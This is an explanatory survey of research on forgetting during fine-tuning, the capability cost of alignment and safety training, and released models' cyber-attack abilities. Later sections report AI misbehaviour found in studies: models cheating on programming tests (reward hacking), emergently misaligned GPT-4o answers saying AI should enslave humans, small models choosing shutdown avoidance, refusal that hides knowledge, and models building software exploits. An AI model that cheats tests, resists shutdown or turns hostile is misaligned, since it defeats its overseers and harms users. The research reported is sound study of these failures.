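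The answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. SFT on correct answers collected once from the original model still caused a great deal of forgetting. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data left little or no forgetting. This takes much less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

The drift explanation doesn't easily explain why the fixed answers failed. By Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematics, the perfect solution closest to the original model consists of that model's correct answers in their original proportions, so SFT on them should cause little drift, but in practice it caused a lot. A likely reason is that the model saw at most five answers to each question and learned their exact wording rather than the whole range of answers they came from.

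Chen and colleagues also measured KL divergence directly, and it predicted forgetting less well than it did in *RL's Razor*. In this table, "fixed own answers" means SFT on answers collected once from the original model, and "another model's answers" means SFT on answers from a much larger Llama model.

| Model and training task | Training | KL divergence | Loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
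| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | Fixed own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | Another model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | RL | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | Fixed own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| | Another model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| | RL | 70.6 | −0.6 |

RL had the lowest divergence and the smallest loss in both cases, but between the two kinds of SFT, more divergence went with slightly less forgetting. The figures also aren't comparable across tasks. The Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing, while a Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Over all the models and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for only 27% of the variation. Pooling tasks with such different scales would weaken any correlation, and the team estimated each divergence from just 100 examples. Even so, a low KL divergence isn't proof that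 a model has kept its abilities.

Chen and colleagues have a different explanation for why RL forgets less. They treat a model's behaviour as a probability distribution with two peaks, one for what it already does and one for its first attempts at the new task. SFT penalises the model wherever it gives too little probability to the target, so the distribution spreads to cover the target and takes some probability from the old peak. RL learns only from what the model produces, so it can move the new peak towards the target and leave the old one alone. In a simulation, SFT lost 12% of its overlap with the old peak while learning the new task, and RL lost hardly any. When the distribution had only one peak, RL did slightly worse than SFT.

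Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the two explanations as complementary, and they lead to mostly the same practical advice. In the simulation, however, RL also starts to cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does. In the extreme case, a model that never gives a correct answer gets no reward and can't learn from its own attempts. Chargeishvili's model, which scored zero on exact calculations in FORM before training, would have had this problem with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

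### When a model runs out of room

Researchers estimate that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes, roughly the plain text of a few novels.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) filled a language model almost to capacity by pretraining it on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without losing any English, as long as the fine-tuning penalised changes in its English.

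This comparison is less clear than it looks because the second model had learned less English to begin with. In a fairer test, models of different sizes started out equally good at English, and the larger ones forgot less, which suggests that spare capacity helps. A model with no spare capacity can't improve at one thing without getting worse at another, whatever the training method.

Lack of capacity probably doesn't cause most forgetting in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment with SFT on Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started out better, but all three sizes lost general performance as they approached high accuracy in chemistry. If capacity had been the main problem, the largest model should have lost less.

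Saturation may still matter for small commercial models. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some of these models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to get the best performance from a model that is cheap to run. Those models may have little capacity left to learn anything new.

### Replaying text that the model writes itself

When a model does have room, replay can prevent most of the damage. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

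$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

*L_new* measures errors on the new task. *L_replay* is the KL divergence between a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training, measured on text like the original training data. The developer chooses *λ* to set how strongly to protect the old behaviour. With a *λ* of 10, a divergence of 0.02 adds 0.2 to the loss.

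Developers often lack a model's original training data, but a language model can generate an imitation of it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 2 million weights to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add with a limit of 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, the model lost each skill as it learned the next. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new task, and mixed those examples into the training data, the model kept all four skills.

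The same approach worked on a Llama assistant with about a billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To produce replay text, they gave the assistant only the marker for the start of a document, and it generated passages such as the opening of a medical paper, a history of Cinderella and Python code. With the KL penalty on this text, the assistant learned Verilog and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

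The form of the penalty matters when the replay text comes from another model's training data. When the team used such text, the KL penalty still worked, but training the assistant to predict the text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Predicting unfamiliar text is a new task, while the KL penalty only requires the assistant to respond to the text as it did before.

A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it makes training slower. Marek and colleagues found that below a certain point, cutting the rate tenfold meant training for ten times as many steps with no further benefit. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, models trained at low rates forgot less but never reached the same skill on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and finish much sooner without the usual forgetting.

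Nearly all of these replay and capacity experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and most involved a single new task. Only the Llama assistant was larger, but its three tests were all multiple-choice, a format that can miss serious damage. The replay text resembled web pages more than conversations, so it may not protect an assistant's ability to follow instructions.

### Does LoRA protect old abilities?

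LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million entries. LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two narrow tables, which at a typical width of 16 have 128,000 entries in total, or 0.8% as many. A smaller change seems likely to do less damage, and Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning but also learned less.

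Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on general text, then compared methods of fine-tuning it on mathematical text. LoRA learned less and forgot more. The comparison covered only one model and one new subject, and it used the same very low learning rate for every method. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, which may explain why it learned less but doesn't obviously explain why it forgot more.

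Abro and Tahir's result was closer to the 2024 one. LoRA mostly kept their models near their starting point. On average, it avoided 86% of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning had done to the models' other abilities. But it also produced only 5% of the accidental improvements.

Fine-tuning with LoRA can still cause severe forgetting. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort short voice commands into seven types. The model's score on a mathematics test fell from 39.3% to zero.

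### Are lost abilities erased or only masked?

A fall to zero may not be due to forgetting, because a model that had forgotten some of its mathematics should still solve a few easy problems. Chen and colleagues found a similar case, in which a Llama model's conversational answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons before SFT on arithmetic puzzles and in none afterward. The model could surely still write a reply, but it may have started treating every message as a puzzle.

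Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation in 2024. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a model first infers which task a prompt calls for, and fine-tuning can make it infer the wrong one. Kotha's team translated prompts into other languages so that they looked less like the fine-tuning data, and some of the missing abilities came back. The weights were the same for both versions of a prompt, so the model must still have had those abilities.

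The explanation is less certain in an experiment Lambert describes. Researchers trained a model to navigate city streets using compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right". SFT lowered the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, whereas RL raised it to 91.8%. Lambert concludes that SFT destroyed the model's spatial reasoning, but a model with intact spatial reasoning would also score close to zero if it kept answering "north".

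HyperRepair's repair method is better evidence of masking. It adds a small network that reads the fine-tuned model's internal activity and corrects it just before the model chooses each word. A gate switches the correction on for general questions and off for the specialist task. The repair raised the voice-command model's mathematics score from zero to 35.8%, close to the original 39.3%. The added network has fewer than 10 million weights, too few to solve the problems by itself, so it must have drawn on mathematical ability that the fine-tuned model still had. Programming recovered less fully. On one test, the score had fallen from 56.1% to 1.8%, and the repair raised it to 36.0%.

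HyperRepair can also produce the correcting network for a newly fine-tuned model without training it separately. A second network, trained on earlier repairs, generates it from the differences between the new model's activity and the original's on 150 general prompts. Across six models, repair raised the average score on 15 general tests from about 82% of the original to 93.4%, closing roughly 60% of the gap. Some of that gain may be new learning, because the correcting networks are trained on worked general examples, and one repaired model scored 65.4% on a test where the original scored 51.4%.

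### Repairs that use the original model

Medical training cut one Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. Abro and Tahir's method of filtering the change in the weights recovered 88% of that drop.

The filter assumes that the useful part of a weight change is concentrated in a few strong patterns, with the rest close to random noise. For a square table of weights, it keeps only patterns more than about 2.9 times as strong as the median one. A much simpler repair takes an average of the old and new weights:

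$$W = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{new}}$$

If a weight has gone from 0.20 to 0.30, averaging with *α* = 0.5 moves it back to 0.25. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, averaging repaired nearly as much damage as filtering. But it kept 56% of the accidental improvements on other tests, compared with 73% for filtering, because it shrinks useful and harmful changes alike.

Tang and colleagues, a different team from HyperRepair's, address the average 33.2-point drop after SFT without changing the weights further. In their method, SFT-as-context, the fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains a definite error, and writes the final reply. For example, when a user describes a meal in another language, the fine-tuned model estimates its nutritional content and the original model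 gives the estimate in the user's language.

| Method | Share of the loss recovered | Performance on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the weight change | 81% | 97.3% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy |
| Averaging old and new weights | 76% | 97.5% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy |
| SFT-as-context | 94% | 92% of the gain from fine-tuning |
| HyperRepair | about 60% | 99.5% of the fine-tuned model's score |

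These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The top three figures are also weak evidence of whether the fine-tuned model kept its abilities, because each method brings back the original weights or the original model. In SFT-as-context, the original model, which has forgotten nothing, writes the final reply. When Tang and colleagues had the fine-tuned nutrition model reconsider its own answer instead, it recognised that a message had nothing to do with food only 17.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% when the original model wrote the final reply.

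These methods show that most of the losses weren't necessary for learning the new skill. Abro and Tahir's filtered models are the clearest evidence, because a single set of weights, no larger than before, performs almost as well on the new task and much better on the old ones. SFT-as-context runs two models for every question, so it can't show that one model could handle both the old and new tasks.

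### How much forgetting is avoidable?

Marek and colleagues conclude that learning something new need not cause forgetting if the model has enough capacity. The evidence supports this for the abilities they measured. But when Thede and colleagues used CapTrack to test a much wider range of abilities, no remedy worked for all of them.

Both findings can be true, because replay keeps a model's behaviour stable only on the replayed text, and an assistant may do many things that never appear there, such as remembering a commitment from earlier in a conversation. Training on the model's own answers depends less on choosing the right text, which makes it attractive when nobody knows which abilities are at risk. Even so, the Llama model that learned to follow instructions by RL, which trains on the model's own answers, lost 3.4 points on other tasks.

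A developer who keeps the original model, mixes in replay and checks a wide range of abilities can probably avoid most of the forgetting that ordinary SFT causes. For a small model close to saturation, some loss is unavoidable, and the developer can only choose which abilities get worse. For large assistants, the most useful missing experiment would combine replay with a test suite as broad as CapTrack, including other languages, long conversations and tool use.

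## Experiments on alignment training and its costs

Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, and it can cause forgetting like any other fine-tuning. Researchers call the capability a model loses this way the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference in test scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

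If a model scores 70 on a set of general tests before alignment training and 66 afterwards, the alignment tax is four points. A negative tax means the scores went up. The result depends heavily on the starting model, because almost any fine-tuning can raise a base model's scores, and that gain can hide a loss elsewhere.

### The first measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether the simplest kind of alignment, a prompt, makes models less capable. They put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each request. On two programming tests, small models did worse with this prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. The small models hadn't forgotten anything, since a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused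 them, and caution that stronger alignment methods might reduce capability more.

Training did cost more in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained by RL on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give these scores for the largest model, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RL | After RL mixed with pretraining text |
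|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with simple arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the effect of replay, in which the team kept training the model on text from GPT-3's original training data during RL. In a smaller model, they also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but even 100 times the usual strength didn't repair the losses. This may be because the penalty applied only to the model's answers to customers' requests, while the KL penalty that worked for Marek and colleagues applied to general text.

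Without solved examples in the prompt, the repair was much less complete. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. Much of the drop was probably due to a change in how the model replies by default, because a version trained only by SFT scored 15.8 without examples and 35.9 with them, slightly better than GPT-3 with examples. The test compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so a wordy reply scores badly even when it is right.

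Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that whether alignment training lowered test scores depended on the size of the model. Small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge and language fell after training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher on questions without examples and about the same when the prompt included solved examples. This suggests that the training taught the large models to respond to questions without examples and changed little about what they could do.

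Bai and colleagues concluded that large models lose almost no capability in alignment training, and they warned against generalising from small models. But they compared their assistants with base models, which made the assistants look better than the other possible starting point would have. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which RL on human preferences weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the most effective remedy they tried.

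### Safety training for reasoning models

Losses were much larger when researchers taught reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Every refusal followed the same short thought in one data set and lengthy reasoning in the other.

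| Version of the model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on refusals with a short thought | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues say this trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment can't establish that, because they didn't also train a copy of the model on 1,000 equally short and repetitive answers about something harmless. Five passes over the same brief thought may have taught the model to stop thinking early on any question, which would lower its mathematics scores even if it could still do the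 mathematics.

In another reasoning model, LIMO, training on the refusals with long reasoning lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one percentage point on the same questions. The long refusals had come from a related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar text does less damage.

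Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that suspicion on a smaller s1.1 model. They had the model rewrite the thoughts and refusals in its own words, and kept the original text wherever a rewrite rambled or commented on the task. Training on the original short refusals cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7%. The model responded safely to 96.3% of harmful requests after training on the rewrites, compared with 99.5% after training on the originals.

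So the model could have learned to refuse without most of the original loss. This agrees with the earlier finding that models forget less when they train on their own answers. However, rewriting also replaced one fixed thought with many different ones, and the variety may have helped. With another set of safety data, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise a harmful request.

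*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) has the model write its own responses throughout training. A copy of the model that has received safety guidance acts as the teacher. It mainly corrects the few words that decide whether a response is safe, whereas SFT adjusts the model on every word.

Mixing general examples into alignment training also limits the loss of general ability. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, trained Llama-2-7B on both general and safety questions with step-by-step reasons. The model's rate of harmful responses was 7.6%, compared with 39.7% after ordinary instruction training, and its average score on general tests was 44.1%, compared with 45.3%.

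### Taking the damage out of a training step

Before updating the weights, Sun and colleagues subtract the part of the training step that would affect the abilities they want to keep.

The method typically needs 100 to 200 examples for each ability to be protected. The main experiments used two sets, one of helpful answers and one of truthful answers. Suppose a toy model has three weights, and the gradient is (2, 0, 0) for helpfulness and (3, 4, 0) for truthfulness. The method shortens the first gradient to length one, which gives *u₁* = (1, 0, 0). It then removes the part of the second that points the same way, leaving (0, 4, 0), and shortens that to *u₂* = (0, 1, 0). To a first approximation, only movement along these two perpendicular directions affects either ability.

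Now suppose the safety gradient is *g* = (0.6, −0.3, 0.5). The method subtracts its overlap with each protected direction:

$$\tilde g = g - (g\cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g\cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

The overlaps are 0.6 and −0.3, so the result is (0, 0, 0.5). The training step moves only the third weight, which still makes the model safer and leaves the other two abilities unchanged. In this toy model, the subtraction removes about 40% of the gradient's length. A real model has billions of weights, so far more directions remain. The gradients change during training, so the method recalculates the protected directions every few steps.

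Sun and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, training it with SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Test | Original | Ordinary safety training | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
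| Broad knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The model kept nearly all its ability to follow instructions, but the subtraction hardly helped with science, and the model's broad knowledge ended up slightly worse than after ordinary training. Like replay, the method seems to protect mainly the abilities its examples represent.

The summary figure in the paper makes the improvement look more general than it was. It averages the relative changes on ten tests, and the subtraction raises it from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from the short factual questions, where the original score was so low that a difference of 2.5 percentage points is a very large relative change. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, argues that researchers should report capability and safety separately rather than as one score, and the table above supports this.

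In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar method that removes less of the safety update. They correct the update only when it opposes the gradient for reasoning, and leave any helpful overlap in place. They report that models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters became safer without losing general reasoning ability. However, they also trained these models on reasoning problems, which may explain part of the result. The mathematical guarantee holds only for small steps, because it ignores the curvature of the loss.

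In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents searched for training methods to fix ten alignment failures. The methods they found closed much of the safety gap while largely preserving general capabilities, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. They did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the same tests.

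### Refusing to answer and being unable to

A model that refuses a question usually gets the same score as a model that doesn't know the answer. To tell the two apart, Zahraei and colleagues asked 26 models what people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa believe, and compared the answers with surveys. In Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, accuracy is the closeness of a model's answer to the survey average:

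$$A = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's answer and *y* the average human answer. If people average 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, its accuracy is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

The team could follow one model, OLMo-32B, through its training. On sensitive questions, such as those about religious tolerance or domestic violence, its refusal rate rose from 9.3% after SFT to 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after RL. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there.

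These accuracy figures don't rule out a loss, because the models might have refused the questions they would have answered least accurately. Zahraei and colleagues therefore examined the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers when they refused. Across the models, these hidden answers matched the surveys slightly better than the open answers did (0.718 compared with 0.690). When the researchers suppressed the internal signal for refusal, the models gave the hidden answers.

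This is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, at least on these topics. But the sensitive set had only 29 questions, and the difference in average accuracy disappeared when the team used a broader set of 222. On nine of the 29 questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but incorrectly, so refusal wasn't the only problem.

A model's poor answer in Swahili may reflect weak Swahili rather than safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing aligned and unaligned models on harmless questions in the same language. It counts any usefulness the aligned model has lost as an effect of safety training.

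Formatting errors, like refusals, can make a low score misleading. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that preference training affected three tasks very differently. Extracting information stayed within five points of its original level, producing structured data got slightly worse, and routing got much worse. Some of the routing errors were temporary formatting failures, but content errors kept increasing as training went on, so formatting alone can't explain the loss.

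Hu and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on reasoning. They switched off the parts of two models that were most useful for telling true answers from false ones. Afterward, the models' internal activity separated true from false hardly better than chance, but still separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly. Hu and colleagues conclude that current safety training is shallow. But safe and unsafe were much easier to separate to begin with, so that distinction should survive more damage.

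### Less variety and worse calibration

Alignment training can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences handled unfamiliar requests better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but gave much less varied answers.

InstructGPT became more decisive in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues had the models choose between pairs of sentences and measured the uncertainty of each choice in bits. A probability split evenly between the two sentences scores 1, and a 90-10 split scores 0.47. On one set of pairs, GPT-3 averaged 0.41, the version trained by SFT 0.24 and the version trained by RL 0.33. Mixing pretraining text into RL brought the average back to 0.41.

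Aligned models may still be able to give more varied answers when prompted to. Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked them to list several possible answers with a probability for each, instead of just one answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Since the weights hadn't changed, much of the narrowing must have been a change in the models' default behavior rather than a loss of ability.

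Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers often sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

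OpenAI reported in 2023 that calibration error on a set of knowledge questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after GPT-4's alignment training. When a model assigns high confidence to wrong answers, users have a harder time deciding which answers to check. But Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that flattening all of an alignment-trained model's probabilities by the same factor restored most of its calibration. The model had become overconfident in general but still ranked its answers sensibly.

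### Alignment during pretraining

Developers usually train models for alignment after they have acquired their abilities, when further training can cause forgetting. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) started during pretraining instead. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations.

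They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios that the documents hadn't covered. After later training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model still chose the misaligned option less often than one pretrained without the documents (9% of the time, compared with 34%).

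Tice and colleagues report that alignment training lowered scores on seven capability tests by no more than four percentage points on average, which they call minimal. Some developers would disagree, since four points can separate competing models. The models were also small, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that small models may lose more capability. The study tested conduct by having models choose between two written options, which is a limited test because a model may act differently when it has a long task and real tools.

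### When useful training makes a model less safe

Training a model to reason can also make it less safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Two other reasoning models built from the same assistant reached 50.7% and 29.5%. The test includes mild requests, such as one for a Spanish swear word, so not every answer counted as harmful was dangerous, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

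Even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a standard collection of ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. This is a side effect rather than a trade-off between capabilities, since a model that stops refusing harmful requests can usually still recognise them.

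Better reasoning doesn't have to make a model less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that further training, including training on another model's outputs, may systematically weaken safety. Yet the three safest of the 32 were all reasoning models. The content of the training therefore seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

### Narrow training with broad effects

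In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

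In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on it didn't become misaligned. The flawed code alone therefore didn't cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on what the answers implied about whoever was writing them.

Later work supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text, that grew stronger in misaligned models. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour, so the earlier training had changed the model's default character without erasing the better one. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in other ways. When told in the training prompts that cheating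 was acceptable, the models still cheated, but most of the other misconduct didn't appear.

Good behaviour has to meet a much stricter standard than bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues' model counts as broadly misaligned even though about 80% of its answers to the selected questions were acceptable. A developer who wants a trustworthy assistant needs good behaviour in nearly every situation, including ones nobody thought to test, so a change that improved behaviour in only a fifth of situations would be disappointing.

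## Released models: capabilities that rise together

Anthropic has tried to make new Claude models better at most work without making them much better at attacking computers. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or lower them relative to its other capabilities. For Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July, it instead avoided training the models on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

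Other skills kept improving in Opus 4.7. The news site The Decoder reports that accuracy on a document-reasoning test rose from 57.1% for Opus 4.6 to 80.6% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's announcement gives no scores for a copy trained without the experiment, so it is unclear how much the experiment held back the model's cyber skills. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only on a limited basis, but it was also less capable in general.

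### Leaving cyber tasks out of training

Opus 5 is a better test case because a later Mythos model, Mythos 5, has about the same general ability. On Anthropic's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. That difference is well within the margins of error, which are about four or five points.

The models' abilities differ widely on some cyber tasks. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and Anthropic switched off the models' safeguards for the tests. An exploit is an attack that uses a software flaw to do something the software should prevent.

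| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Simulated attacks with several stages: solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

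In OSS-Fuzz, a model searches open-source software for flaws without hints, then tries to exploit what it finds. In the Firefox test, it receives known crashes from an old version of the browser and tries to build a working exploit from them.

Opus 5 found flaws on twice as many targets as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained either model on such tasks. The gain looks like transfer from general skills, since someone who gets better at reading and debugging code should also get better at spotting its weaknesses. Anthropic gives the same explanation.

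Opus 5 was further behind Mythos 5 in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Of the Firefox attempts that made any progress, Opus 4.8 turned 13% into full exploits, Opus 5 turned 60% and Mythos 5 turned 98%. Anthropic takes both the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests as signs that Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5. But only OSS-Fuzz tests finding flaws, because the Firefox test supplies the crashes and partial progress there measures the early steps of exploitation. The OSS-Fuzz software was fully patched, so some targets may have had nothing left to find. If so, both models could be near the maximum score, and the test would not show any difference between them.

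Opus 5 also got better at exploitation even though cyber tasks were left out of its training. Its share of full Firefox exploits was six times that of Opus 4.8. On another test, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132. Sonnet 5, another Claude model that Anthropic says was not optimised for cyber tasks, produced none. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 therefore ranged from 0 to 99 without targeted training, so something else must explain most of that range.

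The missing training may still explain why Opus 5 trails Mythos 5, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks it is part of the reason. Mythos 5 could also be larger, or have had other training that happens to help with exploits. Opus 5 was not trained on cyber tasks, but it did learn from public web text, which includes a lot of writing about computer security.

### Attacks on simulated networks

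The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a much smaller gap. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks, and Anthropic reprints its findings. On the first, a company network, the model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which the Institute calls comparable to Mythos 5.

On the second network, which had basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On the third, an industrial control system, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but did not finish. Only Mythos Preview has finished it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once they had access.

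These results don't necessarily conflict with the exploit tests. The Institute builds its networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. An attacker can make a lot of progress by noticing known weaknesses and combining them in the right order, which depends on planning and persistence. General training improves both, so a model may become dangerous at a whole task while it still lags at one of the component skills. However, the networks had no active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be.

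OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed similarly in the Institute's tests earlier in the year. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model solved 71.4% of the hardest individual tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also completed the attack on the company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. According to the article, the Institute regards such skills as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming.

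Digital Today gives a more cautious version, in which the Institute said similar gains could follow if those general advances are improving cyber skills. The caution is justified, because general and cyber skills can rise together in one model after another for more than one reason. The cyber gains could naturally be a by-product of the general ones, but a company that also trained its models on security tasks would get the same pattern. The Claude models are better evidence on this point because Anthropic has said what it left out of their training.

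### One main dimension in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if skills generally rise together. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. For benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and programming, the median was 0.68, only a little below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field.

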